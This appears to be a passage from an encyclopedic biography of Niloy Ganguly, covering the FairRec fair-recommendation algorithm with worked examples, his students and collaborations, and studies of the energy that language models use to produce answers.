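Suppose a system recommends two of four items to each of four customers, who all rate items A, B, C and D at 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. If it recommends the two highest-rated items, every customer sees A and B. A and B then get four exposures each, C and D get none, and the ratings in each customer's list add up to 1.8.

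FairRec makes 4 × 2 / 4 = 2 copies of each item. In the first round, customers 1 and 2 take A, and customers 3 and 4 take B. In the second round, customers 1 and 2 take C, which leaves D for customers 3 and 4. Every item now has an exposure of 2, and the second phase allocates nothing. Two customers have lists worth 1.5 and two have lists worth 1.1.

Customer 3 envies customer 1, whose list is worth 0.4 more. But without A, customer 1's list is worth only 0.5, less than customer 3's 1.1. The same holds for customer 4 and for customer 2's list, and nobody else envies anyone, so the result is EF1. Average utility still falls considerably, from 1 to 0.72, and most of the loss falls on customers late in the order.

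### What the guarantees cover

Patro and colleagues proved that every producer appears on at least one list and that at least n − k producers receive their full maximin share, where n is the number of items and k is the number of places on each list. The result requires more items than places on a list, and at least as many places across all m lists as there are items (k < n ≤ mk).

The exceptions arise because no list can contain the same item twice. Suppose three customers each need two of the items X, Y and Z, and there are two copies of each item. In the first round, customer 1 takes X, customer 2 takes Y and customer 3 takes Z. In the second, customer 1 takes Y and customer 2 takes X. The only copy left is of Z, which customer 3 already has, so the first phase ends early. Customer 3 then takes X or Y from the unlimited supply, and Z ends with an exposure of 1 instead of 2.

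The paper also states that the result is always EF1 for customers, but its argument does not account for the rule against duplicates. The argument is that a customer picks before anyone else's next turn, and so values each pick at least as much as the other person's next one. Only the other person's first pick is unmatched, and removing it ends the envy. But the other person's next pick may be an item that the customer values highly and could not pick because they already had it.

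A case with four customers, six items and three places per list shows that the guarantee can fail. Each item has two copies, and the customers pick as follows:

| Customer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | D | F |
| 3 | C | E | F |
| 4 | A | D | E |

The first three customers like these items best, in this order. Customer 4 values A at 1.0, B and C at 0.9, and the rest at 0.1. By customer 4's second turn, B and C have run out. To customer 4, their own list is worth 1.2, while customer 1's would be worth 2.8, or 1.8 without A. The producers' guarantee does not depend on this step.

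### Tests and the 2022 extension

In the simulations, FairRec met the minimum exposure for nearly all producers. On average, producers lost at most 20% of the exposure they had under top-k lists, and the losses fell on the popular ones. Customers' average utility stayed close to 1, and average envy was very low, although these averages could hide a few customers like customer 4 above. Real customers lose less than those in the four-item example partly because their tastes and locations differ, so an item that one customer gives up may be another's favourite. All these figures use predicted relevance. The study did not show the lists to customers or measure producers' income.

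Biswas, Patro and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms*, extended the work. A platform can now choose a number α between 0 and 1 and guarantee only that fraction of the maximin share. The first phase makes αmk/n copies of each item, rounded down. The new bound on the share of producers who receive the guarantee is

1 − ⌊αmk/n⌋ / (m + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This works out at more than n − αk producers, so at α = 1 it barely improves on the 2020 result, but it is stronger for lower values of α.

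In the four-item example, setting α = 0.5 gives one copy of each item in the first phase. Customers take A, B, C and D in turn, then each adds the best item they lack. The exposures become 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the lists are worth 1.8, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3. Every producer still appears in at least one list, and customers lose much less than at α = 1.

The choice of α also affects how well FairRec answers the objection that equal exposure ignores merit. FairRec guarantees a minimum exposure, not equal exposure, but at α = 1 there is little difference. When k = 20, the Google data has 223,440 places, and the maximin share is 261 for each of 855 businesses. These guarantees take up all but 285 places, so better businesses can gain almost no extra exposure. The comparison with a minimum wage fits only when α is well below 1. If α is too low, however, the guarantee disappears. On Last.fm, the guarantee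 rounds down to zero copies for any α up to 0.4, and FairRec returns the top-k lists.

One of the 2022 experiments guaranteed higher-rated businesses a larger minimum exposure, from 60% of the maximin share at three stars to the full share at five. FairRec met all of these guarantees. Ganguly and his colleagues did not want to make exposure proportional to predicted relevance, as some earlier researchers had proposed, because such predictions are noisy and may already favour popular producers, in which case proportional exposure would reproduce the inequality. The same objection applies to a version of FairSort, by Wu and colleagues, that ties exposure to predicted preferences.

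The 2022 paper also introduced FairRecPlus, which looks for circles of customers who each prefer the next one's list, then gives each customer the list they prefer. It reduced envy but barely changed average utility, which went from 0.9834 to 0.9841 in one Google test. Its worst-case running time grows with the fourth power of the number of customers.

FairRec computes every customer's recommendation list at once. That suits a mass email, but on most platforms customers arrive one at a time. Biswas and colleagues suggested running FairRec on the customers active at a given moment, and left a more robust online version to future work. FairSort has an online version that moves under-exposed producers' items up each list and over-exposed producers' items down, and limits the shift to keep the list's quality above a set threshold.

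Wu and colleagues considered FairRec unsuitable for their online tests and left it out. In their offline tests, it lost considerable recommendation quality on short lists, and its overall results were unstable. They were comparing FairRec with their own method, FairSort, but the weakness on short lists matters because such lists are common on phones. In the online test on Google data, FairSort slowed the growth of unequal exposure but did not stop it.

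### Updates, conferences and links

Producers can also lose exposure when a platform changes its algorithm. In *Incremental Fairness in Two-Sided Market Platforms*, Patro, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) simulated sudden updates to recommendations of Amazon groceries and New York businesses. Depending on the update, exposure changed by more than 100% for between 69% and 99% of items.

These figures probably reflect sudden gains more than losses, since an item cannot lose more than all of its exposure. In the New York test, the old system ranked businesses by rating alone, so it gave every customer the same list. Nearly all businesses started with no exposure. The authors argued that sudden gains can also do harm, because a small producer may let quality slip under the new demand.

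They proposed making the change in several steps rather than moving some customers to the new system first, which would be unfair to those who had to wait for better recommendations. Each step changes exposure as little as possible while guaranteeing every customer a set fraction of the best utility available under the new scores.

During the pandemic, the group applied similar ideas to online conferences, whose participants live in different time zones. In *Scheduling Virtual Conferences Fairly*, Patro, Jana and colleagues (2022) estimated a person's chance of attending a talk by multiplying their interest in it by their availability at that hour. A participant's satisfaction is the sum of these chances over all talks, divided by the sum under that person's ideal schedule. A speaker's satisfaction is the expected audience divided by the largest expected audience possible in any time slot.

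Suppose three people in India and one in America all want to hear the same talk. At an hour that suits only India, three people attend and the American's satisfaction is 0. At an hour when each has a 50% chance of attending, everyone's satisfaction is 0.5, but the expected audience falls to two. The method lets organisers weigh total attendance against the gap in satisfaction between the most and least satisfied participants, and against the same gap for speakers. The formula needs to include attendance because a schedule that suits everyone equally badly has no gap. The authors tested the method on data from three conferences, including the large machine learning conference ICML, but assumed that no two talks run at once.

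In 2025 Ganguly worked with Manjish Pal and Sandipan Sikdar on fair link prediction with overlapping groups. Link prediction estimates which unconnected nodes in a network are likely to connect, for example to suggest new contacts on a social media site. When groups overlap, a system can treat each one fairly and still leave out people who belong to two of them. If a site suggests 50 black men and 50 white women, its suggestions are balanced by gender and by race but include no black women. The 2017 study found that black women were the most under-represented group by race and gender among the promoters of Twitter trends.

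## The research group, Hannover and work on language models, 2021–2026

Pal and Sikdar, Ganguly's co-authors of the work on overlapping groups, were his doctoral students at CNeRG, the research group he founded at IIT Kharagpur. According to IIT Kharagpur's *Team Members*, the group aims to combine graph theory with complex networks to understand how large systems behave. Ganguly's CV lists him as the group's coordinator but gives no founding year.

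By October 2025 CNeRG had seven faculty members and about 40 doctoral students, and networks were only part of its work. Some members studied hate speech, misinformation, disaster response and fairness, and built tools for Indian languages and for text that mixes two languages. Others collected data from phones and sensors to study mental health, education and transport. A newer project aimed to detect security violations automatically, for example in hospital systems.

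### Doctoral students

Ganguly had supervised 24 doctorates by October 2025, and 12 more students were working with him. The first thesis, by Monalisa Mukherjee in 2007, used cellular automata for authentication. Pal's thesis, on fairness, was the 24th. Five of the graduates joined the faculty at IIT Kharagpur, and others took posts elsewhere in India and in Germany.

| Graduate | Year | Thesis subject | Later posts |
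|---|---|---|---|
| Animesh Mukherjee | 2009 | Speech sounds as complex networks | ISI Foundation (Italy), IIT Kharagpur |
| Bivas Mitra | 2011 | Superpeer networks | CNRS (France), Louvain (Belgium), Samsung, IIT Kharagpur |
| Saptarshi Ghosh | 2013 | Evolution and search in online social networks | IIEST Shibpur, MPI-SWS, IIT Kharagpur |
| Tanmoy Chakraborty | 2015 | Communities in large networks | University of Maryland, IIIT Delhi |
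| Sandipan Sikdar | 2018 | Networks that change over time | RWTH Aachen, Leibniz University Hannover |
| Koustav Rudra | 2018 | Summarising tweets during disasters | Leibniz University Hannover, IIT Dhanbad, IIT Kharagpur |
| Abir De | 2018 | Influence in social networks | MPI-SWS, IIT Bombay |
| Abhijnan Chakraborty | 2019 | News recommendation | MPI-SWS, IIT Delhi, IIT Kharagpur |

Some of these collaborations have lasted more than a decade. Ghosh worked with Ganguly on link farming in 2012 and on the energy use of language models in 2025. Mukherjee, now a full professor, co-supervised Sikdar's doctorate with Ganguly. Abhijnan Chakraborty was already Ganguly's master's student in 2011–12, according to IIT Kharagpur's *PhD. Students*.

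The former students also have their own research programmes. *Udbhabon@KGP* (2025), the newsletter of IIT Kharagpur's computer science department, describes Mukherjee's work on content moderation and on fairness in online shopping. Ghosh leads a Max Planck partner group on algorithmic bias at Kharagpur and is an editor-in-chief of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*.

### Hannover and the Leibniz AI Lab

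From January 2021 to December 2022, Ganguly was a visiting professor at L3S, a research centre in Hannover, Germany, headed by the computer scientist Wolfgang Nejdl. He also taught natural language processing at Leibniz University Hannover and co-taught a course on information retrieval.

The visit was part of the Leibniz AI Lab, one of three laboratories that Germany's federal research ministry funded to bring in AI researchers from abroad. Hannover Medical School's *Leibniz AI Lab* lists Nejdl among the lab's five project leaders and mentions plans for eight visiting experts and 12 doctoral and postdoctoral posts. The lab worked on personalised medicine, which fits diagnosis and treatment to the individual patient. It ran from May 2020 to December 2023, according to L3S's *Leibniz AI Lab*, and Ganguly's CV gives its budget as 5 million euros.

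In *A conversation with visiting professors*, Boneß (2023) asked Ganguly why he had joined. "I liked the idea of using AI for precision medicine," he said, and he was also drawn by the chance to work with researchers from all over the world. He described his own research as developing "accurate and fair prediction and recommendation techniques" and pre-training methods for "trustworthy AI systems". In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns general patterns from a large body of data. He advised doctoral students to read many papers and listen to many lectures.

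Most of Ganguly and Nejdl's joint papers were on medicine, the lab's theme. In 2023 they and others published a faster way to pre-train models on gene sequences, so that a model could learn a new task from few examples. Two papers in 2024 covered patients' health records over time and the kinds of error that GPT-4 makes on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

The connection with Hannover continued after the visiting post ended. Sikdar became a junior professor at Leibniz University in November 2022, and Gourab Patro, the first author of the FairRec paper, went to L3S. From 2024 to 2026, an Indian government scheme is funding a 6.6-million-rupee project by IIT Kharagpur and L3S on explaining the output of models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images.

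Ganguly's CV also lists him as a co-investigator on the proposal for CAIMed, a centre for AI in medicine, where he was to lead work on drug design. According to L3S's *CAIMed*, the state of Lower Saxony and the Volkswagen Foundation have since agreed to give the centre about 15 million euros over five years, and Nejdl is the centre's spokesperson.

### Scarce languages, medical text and crystals

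Much of Ganguly's other recent work adapts models to subjects where data is scarce or specialised. With Arijit Nag, Mukherjee and Soumen Chakrabarti, he has studied how to extend language models to languages with little digital text, and how to reduce the cost of processing those languages with commercial models.

He and three colleagues developed MEDVOC (2024), which adapts a model's vocabulary to medical terms before the model is trained to summarise medical documents. In materials science, he worked on CrysXPP (2022), which predicts the properties of crystalline materials and explains its predictions, and on a 2025 model that generates crystal structures guided by a text description.

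### Measuring the energy of an answer

In 2025 Ganguly and Ghosh, with Soham Poddar, Paramita Koley and researchers at Accenture Labs, published two studies of the energy that language models use to produce answers. Accenture partly funded both. Most earlier work had measured the energy used in training, which happens once, whereas a popular model answers queries continually. The second study cites an estimate that ChatGPT handles more than a billion queries a day using about 0.5 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 0.5 watt-hours per query.

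In the first study, *Towards Sustainable NLP*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models with 248 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Six (TinyLlama, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and three versions of Llama) were decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots. The other four were versions of Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model with one part for reading the input and another for writing the output.

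The team took 1,024 examples from each of 11 datasets. The tasks ranged from judging whether a sentence was grammatical to summarising news articles. Most experiments ran on a single graphics processor. Two programs, CodeCarbon and CarbonTracker, sampled the power draw at regular intervals and added up the readings.

The two programs ranked batches of queries in much the same order (rank correlation 0.91), but the amounts they reported matched less closely (linear correlation 0.61). The study's comparisons between settings are therefore more reliable than its absolute figures, which also leave out cooling and other data-centre overheads.

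Energy use depended more on the length of the answer than on the length of the question. A model processes the whole question in parallel and stores the intermediate results, but it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For Mistral-7B, energy use had a correlation of 0.95 with output length and 0.70 with input length.

To separate the effects of input and output length, the researchers held one fixed and varied the other. Energy use rose linearly in both cases. Producing two tokens took only about 12% more energy than producing one, because the energy for the first token includes reading the input. If each further token adds the same amount, a 25-token answer takes nearly four times as much energy as a one-token answer to the same question.

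Once the lengths were equal, the difficulty of the task made almost no difference to energy use. The energy needed to summarise an article was within 1.3% of that needed to copy out its first three sentences, because the models perform the same computation for every token. Hard questions can still use more energy than easy ones, since a model may write much more when it works through them. The researchers left such step-by-step reasoning to later work.

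The largest energy saving came from combining quantization with larger batches. Quantization stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, which saves memory. On its own it nearly doubled energy use, because the computer had to convert the numbers back to 16 bits for each calculation. But it freed memory for larger batches, and processing more queries together reduced the energy per query. A 4-bit model handling 256 queries at a time used about a third of the energy of the 16-bit original handling 64. On average, no model's accuracy fell by 5% or more.

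A service needs enough simultaneous queries to fill such batches, so a small service may not achieve this saving. With few users, quantization could even increase its energy use.

### Asking for shorter answers

If output length drives energy use, the simplest way to reduce it is to shorten the answers. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, measured how much of a typical answer is necessary. They gave 12 models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, 1,024 questions from each of five datasets, most of them factual. They compared the models' answers with the datasets' reference answers, which people had written or Google had extracted from web pages.

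Nearly all the models' answers were much longer than the reference answers. On questions about tweets, the reference answers averaged 4 tokens, GPT-3.5-turbo's 13 and Phi-3-mini's 1,672. The researchers cut every answer off at about 2,000 tokens, so many of Phi-3-mini's probably reached the limit because the model failed to stop, which is a different problem from including too much detail.

Two of the authors then sorted the text of 500 answers into six categories. The examples below show how each category might appear in an answer to "How many legs does a spider have?"

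| Category | Example | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Eight." | 42% |
| Additional information | "Insects have six." | 21% |
| Irrelevant text | "Many films feature spiders." | 18% |
| Explanation | "Spiders are arachnids, which have eight legs." | 11.5% |
| Conversation | "I hope that helps!" | 5% |
| Repetition | "So a spider has eight legs." | about 2% |

Cutting answers off early would not work well, because in about 19% of them the minimal answer did not come first. The team also trained Phi-3-mini further on short human answers, but the model's answers became about 25% longer.

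Adding the simple instruction "Only provide the minimal answer" to the prompt shortened answers by about 60% on average and reduced energy use by 28%. In the best case, it reduced length by 88% and energy use by 58%. Using a separate model to predict a suitable word limit for each question reduced energy use by 26%. Putting ten sample questions and answers in the prompt saved no energy, because the model had to process them all.

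The paper's summary gives the energy saving as 25–60%, but 28% better reflects what the best instruction achieved across models. Energy use falls by less than answer length because the model still has to process the question. For example, if processing the question and generating the answer each take half the energy, a 60% shorter answer saves only 30%.

Poddar and his co-authors also reported that the shorter answers were usually better. They measured quality by overlap with short reference answers, using a score that penalizes extra words, so the measure favours short answers whether or not users prefer them. When asked to convert 29 centimetres into metres, one model gave a full explanation by default but only "0.29", without the unit, under the minimal instruction. They acknowledged that their score was no substitute for human judgement and that brevity does not suit creative writing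 or decisions that need explaining.

Reasoning models make the problem harder because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 553 and 760 tokens on two of the datasets, and 53–74% of that text was reasoning. An instruction that shortened only the final answer would leave most of the text in place.

### Faster answers that use more energy

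The first 2025 study had also found that energy use closely followed response time, with a correlation of 0.996 for Mistral-7B. The researchers suggested using time as a substitute where energy is hard to measure. Their follow-up showed when time is not a reliable substitute.

Dutta, Koley and colleagues (2026) examined speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, in *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies*. In this method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model then doesn't have to generate the correct tokens one by one, but the computation spent on wrong ones is wasted.

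The results depended on the method, the models and the task. The best method made the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna-13B 2.9 times as fast on programming problems and cut its energy use by 60%. On mathematics problems, a simpler method made the smaller Vicuna-7B 1.19 times as fast but increased its energy use by about 30%. With the much larger Llama-70B, all three methods tested on news summaries made the model slower and increased its energy use.

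Managing memory and checking drafts used part of the extra energy and took about 6–10% of the running time in some settings. Response time is therefore a reasonable guide to energy use when the method stays the same, but a poor way to compare different methods.

### Departments and honours

Ganguly became an associate professor in 2009 and a full professor in 2014. From September 2023 he chaired IIT Kharagpur's Center of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence. A year later he founded the Department of Artificial Intelligence, headed it until December 2024, and helped start its bachelor's and master's degrees. From October 2023 to December 2024 he also directed AI4ICPS, which funded applied AI projects and start-ups and ran online courses.

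He became head of the Department of Computer Science and Engineering in April 2025, and IIT Kharagpur still listed him in that post in October 2026. In late 2025 the American company Turing gave him and Abhijnan Chakraborty 2.8 million rupees to build a dataset for improving the reasoning of language models.

The Indian National Academy of Engineering elected Ganguly a fellow in 2018, and the National Academy of Sciences, India, did so in 2025. In 2024 IIT Kharagpur appointed him to the Surojit and Sanchayita Chatterjee chair. His CV also lists a 2023 Faculty Excellence Award, which went to three of the institute's more than 300 professors, and best-paper awards at conferences in 2012 and 2019.

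### Teaching and public work on responsible AI

At Kharagpur, Ganguly helped design a course on AI and ethics, which he has taught recently, and has taught another course mainly about fairness in AI. He spoke at a workshop on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in machine learning in January 2020, and at a summer school on responsible AI in Hannover in August 2023.

In 2025 Ganguly, Rudra and three other researchers organised a workshop on disinformation and misinformation in the age of generative AI at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. The conference also included a contribution by Ganguly, his former student Soumyadeep Roy and others on building trustworthy AI models for medicine.

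Microsoft provided 2 million rupees for Ganguly's research from 2023 to 2025 on how text written by language models differs from text written by people. Alumni donated 10 million rupees for his work on responsible image and text processing from 2024 to 2026. IIT Kharagpur funds another project he leads, on responsible AI for decentralised online platforms.

In the first energy study, Poddar and colleagues called on companies that offer models online to report the energy used along with each answer, because outsiders can't reliably estimate it from response time, which also depends on network delays and other users' traffic. In the second, Poddar and colleagues argued that models should by default give minimal answers with a limited amount of extra information, and leave users to ask for more.
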